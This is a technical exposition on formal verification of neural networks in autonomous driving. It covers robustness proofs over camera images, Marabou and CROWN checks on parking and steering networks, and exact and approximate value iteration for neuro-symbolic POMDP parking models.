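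Even a perfect verifier must be given the set of inputs to check. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "intruder straight ahead and closer than this distance", because direction and distance are among the network's inputs. The inputs to a network that processes camera images are pixel brightness values, and no known formula picks out the arrays that show a pedestrian.

Most researchers prove robustness around a real photograph, allowing every pixel to change by a small amount, and call the resulting set of images a ball. A small ball excludes nearly all the images a driver would recognize as the same scene. If the camera moves enough to shift a black-and-white edge by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white, which puts the new image far outside a ball that allows one or two brightness steps. A ball large enough to contain the shifted image also contains vast numbers of speckled images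 that no camera could take. The verifier may then find a violation among these, in which case the engineer learns nothing about how the network would behave on the road.

One competition benchmark defines changes to the image by camera movement, which has a physical meaning. It covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. Some researchers instead put an image-generating network in front of the network under test, so that the inputs become a distance and a few numbers describing the surroundings. Proofs about whole drives also use this method, but they cover only the images that the generator can produce.

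### Audi's network and a learned definition of a bend

Cheng and colleagues had a computer learn the missing definition. They studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive towards and the direction it should face there. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network's output never steers the car far to the left".

People labelled images according to whether the road bent right. The team then trained a small second network, the characteriser, to reproduce those labels from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers. The verifier checks whether any set of values in that layer makes the characteriser output "bends right" while the remaining layers produce a far-left output. It can ignore the millions of neurons before that layer because every image produces some set of values there.

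Allowing every possible set of values is too broad, since many correspond to no real image. The team therefore recorded the values produced by training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, noting the range of each neuron and, where that was too loose, the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers only values inside these limits, so a monitor must check the current values while the car drives and raise a warning if they fall outside. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof holds as long as a stated assumption does.

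The method proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight, which on a sharp bend would also take the car off the road. The characteriser did not work for some properties. For example, it did little better than chance at detecting vehicles in neighbouring lanes, probably because the late layers had already discarded that information.

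The proof depends on the characteriser, because it leaves out any right-hand bend that the characteriser fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the missed training images are safe. That figure can be misleading. Suppose 2 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses half of them. Then γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee is 99 per cent, although the proof covers only half the bends. The monitor doesn't catch these misses, because it checks only the range of the values.

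### A parking agent with 61 lidar rays

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so its readings have a direct physical meaning and are easier to specify than pixels. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues from the University of Genoa, Audi and elsewhere examined a network that parks a simulated Audi e-tron. The network takes in the five latest frames, each containing 61 lidar readings and some signals from the car, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse five times a second. It parks successfully in 96 per cent of attempts.

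The team used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, on three situations taken from successful runs. In one, the car has a vehicle on either side of the parking space, in another it has one behind it, and in the third it has two on its left. For each situation, the researchers specified two dangerous outputs, such as strong acceleration with the wheels turned hard left. Marabou ruled out all six when the sensor readings were clean.

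The six descriptions leave gaps. When a vehicle is behind the car, they cover reversing with the throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 and at 0.75 or above, so a network that reversed at 0.6 would pass both checks.

The researchers then added noise to the lidar readings, running 1,000 trials for each combination of noise level and constraint. Violations appeared, reaching 11 per cent for hard-left acceleration under Gaussian noise. At higher noise levels they usually became rarer again, in many cases because the car stayed still. Bellotti and colleagues see a benefit in this, since a stationary car can ask the driver to take over. But by then the noise had pushed many readings outside the network's training range, so the car's tendency to stop has been observed but not proved.

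Each query concerned one recorded situation, with or without one random sample of noise. When every input is a fixed number, the network has only one possible output, and running it once gives the same answer as Marabou. The study therefore used Marabou, a verification tool, to run tests. The researchers list checking ranges of inputs as future work.

If a thousand tests produce no violations, the true violation rate is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for that situation and that type of noise. At that rate, a car making five decisions a second would still commit a violation about once a minute while it remained in a comparable situation.

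Random samples give much weaker evidence about the worst case. Five frames of 61 rays make 305 readings. If each could be off by a fixed amount in either direction, there would be 2³⁰⁵, or about 6 × 10⁹¹, extreme combinations, and random sampling would almost certainly miss a small dangerous group among them. A proof would require giving Marabou a range for each reading, such as the measured distance plus or minus 5 centimetres, and having it check every combination within those ranges. The noise would also need a limit, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. This caveat does not apply to the violations that Bellotti and colleagues found, because each is a specific input with a bad output.

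### Steering through every blend of clear and fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified neural networks on sets of images. They trained four networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an arterial road. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and the other on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car drives at a constant 20 miles per hour, and part of it crosses the lane edge if its centre strays more than 0.67 metres from the middle of the lane.

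At many points along the road, the simulator renders the same view twice, once clear and once degraded. The set to verify is every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{degraded}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Networks of this size are manageable because the blend strength s is the only unknown. The team divides the range of s into 16 parts, bounds the steering on each part with CROWN, and keeps the worst result. With only four parts, one bound was 7 per cent over the limit.

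The limit comes from a simple model of a turning car. A steering error δ held for T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

$$\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\delta$$

With T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.67 metres. A network passes if its average steering deviation from its own clear-weather output over the whole route stays within that tolerance for every choice of strengths, which may differ from point to point. The researchers also drove three laps in each condition. The table omits the clear-weather cases, where the deviation is zero by definition.

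| Road | Training | Condition | Furthest from lane centre | Bound within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
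| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The verdicts agree with the simulated driving in ten of twelve cases, and no network that passed left its lane. In the other two cases, the network failed verification but stayed in its lane. For both, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength that push the average over the limit, by 18 and 21 per cent, so no sound method could have passed them. No single strength pushes the average over the limit, and the simulator applies one strength to the whole road.

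The last two rows are less reassuring, because the network that passed in low sun used up the entire margin, while the one that failed at night stayed within 0.30 metres. The bound measures only how far the weather changes the steering, so it leaves out the 0.40 metres by which the same network already strays on this road in clear conditions.

One calculation on the arterial road covers 133 points. The criterion is an average, so the worst strength at one point doesn't depend on the strengths elsewhere. The verifier therefore computes 133 × 16 = 2,128 separate bounds, which takes a few minutes. Ghalan and colleagues stress that trying ten strengths at each point would mean 10¹³³ combinations, which is correct but makes the task sound harder than it is.

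The blends may not resemble real weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In a standard fog model, suppose dense fog lets through 61 per cent of the contrast at 5 metres and 5 per cent at 30 metres. Fog of half that density lets through 78 and 22 per cent. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps 80 and 52 per cent, so distant lane markings remain much too visible. A stronger blend that matches the far markings makes the near ones too faint. Blends of day and night are also unrealistic, because the simulator switches on the headlights when the sun is below the horizon, and a blend shows them half on in half daylight. The team tried a mathematical fog model but abandoned it because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. Their proof therefore covers the two rendered endpoints and the artificial images between them, which may contain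 no real intermediate fog.

This affects the paper's most striking claim, that failures can go undetected between test conditions. For the clear-trained arterial network, the average deviation is 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it is 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. The paper attributes the cars' lane departures to these intermediate peaks. But the laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within tolerance, so something other than the peaks must have caused the departures. Nobody has yet driven the cars at the intermediate strengths.

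The average is one possible cause. The 133 points are 1.6 seconds apart, so an error of ten times the tolerance at 13 consecutive points would last about 20 seconds. The route average would still pass if the steering were perfect elsewhere, but by the team's formula, the car would leave its lane in 0.6 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a test based on the worst single frame rejected networks that drive well. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but CROWN then proves only a statement about average steering, and the inference that the car will stay in its lane relies on experience.

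The reaction time of 1.85 seconds is also empirical. The team fitted it on the highway, using the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane, so the agreement on the highway is partly a result of the fitting. The arterial road is a fairer test because they kept the value unchanged there. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of values that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. On the arterial road, using 1.5 seconds would raise the tolerance by 52 per cent, and the patterns that caused the network trained on all four conditions to fail would no longer count as failures. The tolerance is just as sensitive to speed. At 60 miles per hour, with the same reaction time, it would shrink to a ninth of its value, or less than a tenth of a degree.

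The verified images also come only from fixed points along the route. If the car drifts half a metre to one side, its camera records a different image, and the network's next steering command depends on that image. A proof that covers those commands has to track where the car can be at each step.

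## Assumptions that give the problem a finite form

Yan and colleagues make value iteration computable by restricting the model of the car. The car can still be anywhere in a continuous area, but every alpha-function is constant on each of finitely many regions. If the regions also have flat sides, a computer can store the function exactly, as a list of regions and numbers.

### The parts of the model

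They call the model a neuro-symbolic POMDP, because a neural network does the perceiving and conventional rules do the deciding. It consists of:

- a finite set of local states, which hold what the car remembers, such as the parking spot it currently prefers;
- a finite set of percepts;
- a continuous set of environment states, each a list of real numbers, such as the car's coordinates;
- a finite set of actions, and a rule for which of them the car may take, given its local state and percept;
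- a perception function, which gives exactly one percept for each combination of local state and environment state;
- a rule for how the local state changes, which may involve chance;
- a rule for how the environment changes, which may also involve chance but allows only finitely many outcomes for each action.

A local state and a percept together form one of the agent states, of which the parking problem has 32.

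In each step, the car chooses an action based on its agent state. The local state and the environment then change, and the network maps the new environment state to the next percept. The network may depend on the local state, so a car could switch to a more accurate sensor as it nears its spot. In the researchers' second example, on aircraft collision avoidance, the local state includes the previous advice to the pilot, and each of the nine possible pieces of advice has its own network.

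The rule for the local state uses the percept, not the true position. Two parking cars a centimetre apart can therefore differ in whether they switch to the other spot if a border learned by the network lies between them.

The car always knows its agent state and is uncertain only about the environment.

### Sixteen percepts and 62 polygons

The Bellman backup adds up a term for each percept, and a plan must specify what to do after each one. Having finitely many percepts keeps both the sum and the set of instructions at each step finite. TaxiNet outputs a distance, which can take infinitely many values, so its designers would first have to round it. Rounding to the nearest 10 centimetres across the permitted 16 metres gives about 160 percepts, before counting the angle. Finer rounding would further increase the already large number of possible plans.

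The network must also be piecewise linear if the regions are to have flat sides. Suppose the percept is cell $i$ whenever its score $z_i$ is the highest:

$$z_i(x) \ge z_j(x) \quad \text{for every other cell } j$$

For a fixed choice of which hidden units are on, every score is a linear formula in the car's two coordinates, so these 15 conditions are linear inequalities. Another 14 inequalities specify which units are on. Together they describe a polygon, which may be empty. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't change which is highest, so it doesn't move the borders. A separate rule assigns points exactly on a border to one side.

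For the parking network, Yan and colleagues obtained a perception partition with 62 polygons for 16 percepts, an average of nearly four each. A percept can need several polygons because the border between two cells can bend wherever a hidden unit switches on, and a single list of linear inequalities cannot describe a region with an inward bend.

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, compare two classifiers for a similar parking area. A linear classifier with boundaries at whole-number coordinates divides the area into 16 squares, while a ReLU network with 10 hidden units divides it into irregular polygons. They then compute a strategy using the squares.

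With curved units, such as sigmoids, the percepts can still divide the area into finitely many regions, but the regions generally have curved borders. The theory still applies because it needs only finitely many regions, but software that stores regions as polygons can't represent curved borders exactly. Replacing each curve with straight pieces makes the regions polygons again, but some positions near a border may then get the wrong percept, and any result applies to the approximate network.

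### Rewards and motion that keep the pieces finite

A backup also involves rewards and motion, so a finite perception partition is not enough. Yan and colleagues assume that any division of the states into finitely many connected regions has a second finite division, called its preimage partition. All states in one region of the preimage partition earn the same reward for the same action and have the same probability of moving into each region of the original division.

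The parking problem satisfies this assumption. The reward depends only on the percept and the preferred spot, and the probability of drifting sideways is 0.2 everywhere. A penalty that rose smoothly as the car approached a wall would violate it, since no two distances would have the same reward. A modeller could approximate this penalty with steps. If the penalty rises from 0 to 100 and is divided into ten equal steps with values at their midpoints, the error at each time step is at most 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error in the total discounted reward is at most 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50.

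Finite branching excludes continuous noise in the motion. Suppose a car moves forward by a random distance between 0.9 and 1.1, with all values equally likely. As its starting point moves forward across a strip 0.2 wide, its probability of crossing a given border rises steadily from 0 to 1. The plan's value therefore changes gradually across that strip instead of jumping. If a modeller allowed only the distances 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the analysis would miss a collision that happens only at 0.95.

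For the regions to remain polygons, the motion must also be piecewise linear. Suppose a region consists of the points that satisfy $w_k \cdot x + b_k \ge 0$ for each $k$, and an action moves the car from $x$ to $Dx + c$, where $D$ is a matrix and $c$ a fixed shift. To find the starting points from which the car lands in the region, substitute the landing point into each inequality:

$$(D^{\top} w_k) \cdot x + (b_k + w_k \cdot c) \ge 0$$

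The result has the same number of inequalities and is still linear. Computing in the other direction, from a starting region to its landing region, uses the inverse of $D$. The 2022 paper therefore requires the motion to be invertible as well as piecewise linear. A car that brakes to a standstill within one step doesn't meet this condition, because many starting speeds end at zero.

Braking in a straight line does fit if the car is still moving at the end of the step. When a car moving at speed $v$ accelerates at a rate $a$ for a time $t$, its position increases by $vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ and its speed by $at$. For any one action, $a$ and $t$ are fixed numbers, so both formulas are linear in position and speed. The aircraft example uses the same equations for altitude and climb rate.

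### Why a backup preserves the form

With these assumptions in place, Yan and colleagues prove a closure theorem. Suppose the value of every belief is the maximum over a finite set $\Gamma$ of piecewise constant alpha-functions:

$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \int \alpha(s)\, b(s)\, ds$$

After one Bellman backup, the value is again the maximum over a finite set of piecewise constant alpha-functions.

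The proof begins with one alpha-function, one action $a$ and one observation $o$, which here is the next agent state. It defines

$$\alpha^{a,o}(s) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s', o \mid s, a)\, \alpha(s')$$

The quantity $\alpha^{a,o}(s)$ is the contribution that $\alpha$ makes to the value of starting in $s$ if the car takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. It is a sum instead of an integral because branching is finite. The function $\alpha$ is constant on each region of a finite partition. All states in the same region of the preimage partition have the same probabilities of reaching the regions of that first partition, so $\alpha^{a,o}$ is constant on each region of the preimage partition.

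The next step removes the awkward part of Bayes' rule. The updated belief $b^{a,o}$ has the probability of the observation as its denominator, and the Bellman backup multiplies the value of that belief by the same probability. The two cancel:

$$\Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V(b^{a,o}) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \int \alpha^{a,o}(s)\, b(s)\, ds$$

The right-hand side involves only the old belief, so nobody has to compute the new one to carry out the backup.

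It remains to put the observations together. For each action, choose one old alpha-function $\alpha_o$ for every observation $o$ and form

$$R_a + \gamma \sum_o \alpha_o^{a,o}$$

where $R_a$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. There are finitely many choices, and each sum is constant on the pieces that result from laying finitely many finite partitions on top of one another. The maximum over these functions is the new value function, which proves the theorem.

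### One backup by hand

In an invented example, a car drives along a strip 4 metres long towards a wall at the far end. The network outputs "far" at positions below 2.4 metres and "near" from there on. The action "forward" moves the car 1 metre with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 the wheels slip and it moves only half a metre. Moving earns no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the next percept is "near", the car will park. Parking is worth 10 between 2.4 and 3.2 metres, and 4 beyond 3.2 metres, where the car is too close to the wall. If the next percept is "far", the car will stop permanently, which is worth 0. The task is to find the value of this plan from every starting position in the "far" region, from 0 to 2.4 metres. Yan and colleagues compute this value with four operations, which they call image, split, preimage and product.

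The image is the set of places where the car can end up. A full move takes the region to the interval from 1 to 3.4, and a slip takes it to the interval from 0.5 to 2.9.

Splitting cuts each image wherever the percept or the stored value changes. It cuts the full-move image at 2.4 and 3.2, but cuts the slip image only at 2.4 because that image ends before 3.2.

Taking the preimage maps the cuts back to the starting positions. Subtracting 1 for the full move puts cuts at 1.4 and 2.2, and subtracting 0.5 for the slip puts a cut at 1.9.

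The product combines the two sets of cuts. A single calculation then gives the value for each of the four resulting intervals:

| Starting position | Value after a full move | Value after a slip | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 to 1.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 2.2 to 2.4 | 4 | 10 | 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68 |

These four numbers cover infinitely many positions without rounding. A grid of half-metre cells would treat starts at 2.1 and 2.3 metres as the same state, even though the plan is worth 9 from one and 4.68 from the other.

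The integral over a belief becomes a short sum. For example, if the car is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.4 metres, the plan is worth 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.68, or about 7.24.

In two dimensions the cuts are lines instead of points, but the operations are the same, so exact value iteration is possible in principle. The number of functions still grows very quickly, as it does with finitely many states, and the number of regions within each function also grows. In the strip, one backup cut a single interval into four.

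### A value function with infinitely many pieces

Each backup produces finitely many pieces, but the number of pieces can grow without bound, and the value function that value iteration approaches may not be piecewise constant. Two cars with the same percept may receive different percepts later, even after the same actions, and therefore have different values. A finite number of cuts may not be enough to separate all such cases.

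For example, suppose a car drives round a 1-kilometre ring road in steps of √2 − 1 kilometres, or about 414 metres. The network outputs "town" on one half of the road and "country" on the other, and the car receives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in town. Looking one step ahead adds two cuts, at the positions from which the car would land exactly on a border, and looking two steps ahead adds two more. Because the step length is an irrational fraction of the loop, the cuts never coincide, and the value over an endless run jumps at infinitely many positions. With steps of exactly 400 metres, the car would return to its starting point after five steps and there would be only ten cuts.

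Discounting makes a finite approximation good enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 steps are again enough to keep the error below 0.01, so a function with 132 cuts is that close to the true function everywhere on the ring road.

Discounting can also reward a car for postponing a crash. In the 2022 paper, Yan and colleagues model two cars, one of which tries to crash into the other, with a discount factor of 0.6. From some positions, the targeted car can't avoid a crash before reaching its parking spot, and the computed strategy moves it away to delay the impact.

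The parking problem is much easier than the ring road. Every completed move covers a whole unit, so the car's position within its unit square never changes. Suppose we cut the parking area into its 16 unit squares, stack them and draw all the learned borders on a single square. Two cars that start in the same unit square and the same piece of this drawing will always get identical percepts if they take the same actions and drift at the same times. The continuous problem is therefore equivalent to a finite one with a state for each combination of piece, unit square and preferred spot. The 2022 game is similar. Its cars move half a unit at a time between square cells, and the partition ends up as an 8-by-8 grid for each car.

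Success on the parking problem is therefore limited evidence about cars whose moves vary in length.

### A car that turns

Yan and colleagues chose an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They note that their finite representation would not work for HorizontalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to turn, because its motion maps polyhedra to shapes that are not polyhedra. The obstacle is the motion rather than the networks, since other researchers have computed exact preimages for the HorizontalCAS networks. The same problem arises for any car that steers.

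Let θ be a car's heading. If the car drives straight ahead for 1 metre from the point (x, y), it ends at

$$(x + \cos\theta,\; y + \sin\theta)$$

Cars that start from the same point with headings between 0 and 90 degrees and travel one unit end up along a quarter of a circle, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe. The preimage has the same problem, because to land beyond the line x = 2, a car must start with x greater than 2 − cos θ, and that boundary is curved when plotted against the heading θ. Working back a single step is enough to produce a region that the software can't store.

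One remedy is to allow only certain headings, such as 24 spaced 15 degrees apart. From a known heading, driving straight or turning by 15 degrees along an arc of fixed radius moves the car by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, so polygons remain polygons. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) lets the environment's motion depend on the local state, which could hold the heading. In the parking problem, this would raise the number of agent states from 32 to 768. Restricting the headings would also make the model inaccurate, because a real car can point in any direction. A car heading halfway between two permitted directions would be about 1.3 metres to the side of its predicted position after driving 10 metres.

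Another remedy keeps the heading continuous and replaces the cosine and sine with straight segments. If each segment spans 10 degrees, the error is less than 4 millimetres in each coordinate per metre driven. This is far more accurate, but it makes the heading a third dimension, so the solver has to handle polyhedra instead of polygons. A varying speed adds a further difficulty, because the distance covered in each direction is then the product of two unknown quantities. The result would also be exact only for the approximate car. A proof about the real car would have to allow for the error at every step. The car could then land anywhere in a small area, so it would no longer have finitely many outcomes.

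The model also checks for collisions only at the end of each step. Yan and colleagues study a version of the parking problem in which the obstacle is a square where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2. A car at (0.8, 1.1) that moves right and drifts ends at (1.8, 2.1). Both points are outside the obstacle, so the car incurs no penalty, even though the straight line between them crosses the obstacle. Shorter steps reduce this error but lengthen the planning horizon. Enlarging the obstacle in the model would also work, but it would rule out some safe manoeuvres.

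### A network that reads images and makes mistakes

The perception function takes the environment state as input. In the published examples, the state is a short list of numbers, with two coordinates for the parking car and three quantities for the aircraft. The 2023 game includes a network trained on real driving data to judge whether a pedestrian will cross, but its inputs are the positions of a box around the pedestrian at two successive moments. The model leaves out the system that finds the pedestrian in the video and draws the box.

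To include a camera, an engineer would need a function that gives the image for each environment state. If that function were also a ReLU network, its combination with the perception network would still be piecewise linear. The linear regions would divide the space of positions, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. But by the formula for a single layer, 10,000 hidden units can cut a plane into about 50 million regions, and each further layer can divide those again. Changes in light and weather would have to become extra coordinates of the environment, since the model allows only one percept per state.

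That restriction matters even without a camera, because real detectors err at random. Suppose the car on the strip stands still and is equally likely to be at 2.0 metres, where the correct percept is "far", or at 2.6 metres, where it is "near". The detector gives the wrong percept 2 per cent of the time, but the model assumes it never does. If the car is at 2.6 metres and the detector wrongly gives "far", the belief gives the true position probability zero. A correct "near" on the next reading then has probability zero under the model, so Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

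When the model includes the error rate, the car recovers from a wrong first reading. That reading leaves a probability of 0.02 for the true position, a second reading of "near" raises it to 0.5, and a third reading, also "near", raises it to 0.98. This assumes that the errors are independent.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring percepts to be deterministic and discrete is a limitation, but say it suits networks that detect and locate objects. They leave more general random perception to future work. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), which builds on the 2023 game, still uses a trained ReLU classifier, a finite set of percepts and motion with finitely many outcomes.

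Simple random errors fit into the model if the modeller treats them as part of the environment. The environment state gets a hidden flag as an extra coordinate, which is 1 when the detector is about to err. At each step the flag becomes 1 with probability 0.02, and the perception function reverses the network's answer whenever the flag is 1. Given the flag, the percept is certain again, and the motion still has finitely many outcomes. For glare that lasts several frames, the flag can keep its value from one step to the next with high probability. Adding the flag doubles the number of regions, and the error rate must be constant within each region. The rate has to come from tests of the detector, because nobody can determine it from the network's weights.

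## Bounding the value of a parking strategy: algorithm and results

Exact value iteration is slow because each backup covers every belief the car could hold, even though a car that starts from a known belief will reach only some of them. Yan and colleagues therefore use NS-HSVI, an approximate method that adapts the older heuristic search value iteration algorithm to their model. It works outwards from one starting belief, keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best reward achievable from there, and stops when the two bounds are close enough.

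### One search in the parking bay

The earlier example of a single parking bay, which is free with probability b, illustrates the older algorithm. The car can park, wait, or look with a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time. Waiting for ever earns 0, so 0 is a lower bound for every b. A car that knew whether the bay was free would park only if it was, earning 10 with probability b, so 10b is an upper bound. At b = 0.5, the best expected reward lies between 0 and 5.

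The search picks the action with the highest upper bound. If the action turns out to be worse than its bound, the bound falls and the search moves on to another action. One backup at b = 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 4.5, with looking and waiting tied. If the search tries looking, a "free" reading leads to b = 0.9, with bounds of 0 and 8.9, and an "occupied" reading leads to b = 0.1, with bounds of 0 and 0.9. These upper bounds hold because the value function bends upwards, so it can't rise above a straight line between known upper bounds at two points. The readings are equally likely, so the search follows the "free" one, where the gap between the bounds is wider.

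At b = 0.9 the car could park at once for an expected reward of 4, which becomes the new lower bound there. The upper bound falls to 8.01. The search then returns to b = 0.5 and repeats the backup. Looking, then parking after a "free" reading, is still worth 1.8, and no action can be worth more than 4.05. The true value with unlimited decisions is about 3.6, and further searches move both bounds toward it.

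Discounting multiplies a gap $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so the gap matters less at the start. Each search therefore stops going deeper once the gap is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the user wants at the starting belief. For a parking car with no obstacles, a discount factor of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.001, this threshold passes 5,000 after 70 steps. No gap can be wider than that, so no search goes beyond 70 steps.

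### Bounds for a continuous position

NS-HSVI stores the lower bound as a set of alpha-functions. The set starts with one constant function, the reward the car is sure to get by repeating a single action forever. This reward is 0 when there are no obstacles. A backup at a belief finds the best action and the best existing function to continue with after each possible observation. It then combines these into one new function using image, split, preimage and product operations.

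An exact backup would try every combination of functions, up to $5 \times N^{32}$ in the original parking problem, whereas an NS-HSVI backup adds at most one function. The new function is a valid lower bound for every belief, because it never exceeds what some strategy could earn from each position. To save computation, the algorithm computes it only on regions that are possible under the current belief and fills in the worst conceivable reward elsewhere.

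The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each with a number that its value cannot exceed. For the bay, any belief is a mixture of "certainly free" and "certainly occupied", so two entries are enough to bound every other belief. The parking square has infinitely many positions, and no finite list of beliefs can be mixed to produce all the others. NS-HSVI therefore finds the best available mixture $b'$ and adds a correction for how far it is from the true belief $b$:

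$$K(b,b') = \tfrac{1}{2}(U-L)\int |b(s)-b'(s)|\,ds$$

Here $U$ and $L$ are the largest and smallest conceivable total rewards. Yan and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the values of two beliefs differ by at most $K$.

The correction can be large. If $U$ is 5,000 and $L$ is 0, it is 500 between two beliefs that are uniform over unit squares and overlap by 90 per cent. It is 5,000 between two beliefs that each put the car at a different single point, even if the points are only a millimetre apart, so an upper bound for one belief doesn't help bound the other.

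### What the theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues prove that NS-HSVI always stops, and that when it does:

- the two bounds at the starting belief differ by at most $\varepsilon$;
- the best achievable reward lies between them;
- a car that chooses each action by looking one step ahead with the lower bound earns, on average, at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best.

The proof relies on the discount and on each action having finitely many outcomes. It gives no estimate of the running time, which depends on how many beliefs the search visits.

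All three statements apply only to the starting belief. The bounds at other beliefs are valid but may be far apart, so the statements don't cover a car that starts somewhere the starting belief excluded. The theorem also assumes that the computer can calculate the bounds exactly, which depends on how it stores a belief.

### Particles and regions

A particle belief is a list of exact positions with a weight for each. To update it, the program moves every particle, drops those that would have produced a different percept and rescales the remaining weights. The quantities NS-HSVI needs are then finite sums, and the theorem holds for any initial particle belief.

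This list has a weakness, because it will almost never include the car's true position. If the car is slightly to one side of every particle, it may receive a percept that none of them predicted, and the update then removes every particle. Robotics software usually deals with this by scattering many new particles, which takes a lot of computation.

A region belief instead spreads probability evenly over one or more polygons. In an invented example, the parking car is in the bottom-left cell, somewhere in a rectangle spanning 0.3 to 0.7 horizontally and 0.45 to 0.95 vertically. Its area is 0.2, so the probability density is 5. The car moves right, drifting upwards with probability 0.2, and the new percept is the second cell up in the second column. As before, the learned lower border of that cell is at a height of 0.9.

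| Motion | Heights inside the new cell | Area | Density | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.08 |
| Drift | 1.45 to 1.95 | 0.20 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.20 |

The probabilities add up to 0.28. Dividing by this total gives the new belief, which assigns probability 2/7 to a thin strip and 5/7 to a full rectangle. The expected value of a plan is again a sum of values, each multiplied by a density and by the area where the plan's region and the belief's region overlap.

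The update worked because each motion only slid the rectangle along. In general, a uniform density has to stay uniform on each piece. Yan and colleagues show that this holds if every motion is invertible and its inverse has a piecewise constant Jacobian determinant, meaning that the motion scales volume by a constant factor on each piece. Halving a car's speed meets this condition because the density doubles. Air resistance violates it because drag grows with the square of the speed, which bunches fast cars together more than slow ones. Turning meets the condition, since driving along a heading doesn't change volume, but the problem of curved sides remains.

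Computing the exact upper bound for region beliefs would require many polygon intersections. NS-HSVI approximates it by comparing beliefs only where the heaviest group of overlapping regions intersects. The result is exact when the belief consists of one region. With several regions, it is guaranteed to be an upper bound only under a further condition, and in the example a single move split the belief into two regions.

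### Results on two parking areas

For the experiments, Yan and colleagues simplified the problem to one parking spot and removed the sideways drift in every run but one. In the runs below, the car's only uncertainty is therefore about where it started. The larger area is eight units on a side, with four obstacles, 64 percepts and a network of 15 hidden units. The discount factor is 0.8 throughout.

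| Area | Starting belief | Time | Regions in all alpha-functions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, no obstacle | 3 particles | 32.7 s | 80,494 | 2389.3309 | 2389.3333 |
| 4 by 4, no obstacle | 5 particles | 36.3 s | 42,224 | 2047.9989 | 2048.0000 |
| 4 by 4, no obstacle | 1 region | 99.1 s | 36,467 | 2047.9992 | 2048.0000 |
| 8 by 8, four obstacles | 3 particles | 1,820 s | 1,410,799 | 343.5969 | 343.5974 |
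| 8 by 8, four obstacles | 5 particles | 1,337 s | 547,753 | 343.5970 | 343.5974 |
| 8 by 8, four obstacles | 1 region | 2,075 s | 550,685 | 343.5964 | 343.5974 |

These values are easy to check by hand. The car collects 1,000 at every step it spends in its spot, so arriving after $n$ moves and staying is worth $5{,}000 \times 0.8^n$, which is 2,560 for three moves, 2,048 for four and 343.5974 for twelve. The first row is the average for a car that needs three moves from two of its starting points and four from the third. In the larger area, the car reaches its spot in twelve moves without hitting anything.

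The bounds are tight. The widest gap between them, in the first row, is 0.0024, about a millionth of the value. All but the first two of the six runs meet the team's stated accuracy of 0.001.

The main problem is that computation time grows quickly with the size of the area. With one obstacle, the computation took 42 to 88 seconds for the small area and roughly 20 to 40 times longer for the area with sides twice as long. Reading the stored functions and working out the car's actions took another 158 to 474 seconds in the larger area. These times are for a network with two inputs and 15 hidden units, and a discount factor under which a reward loses about half its value every three steps. Computation generally takes longer as the discount factor approaches 1.

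### The aircraft, and a comparison with a finite solver

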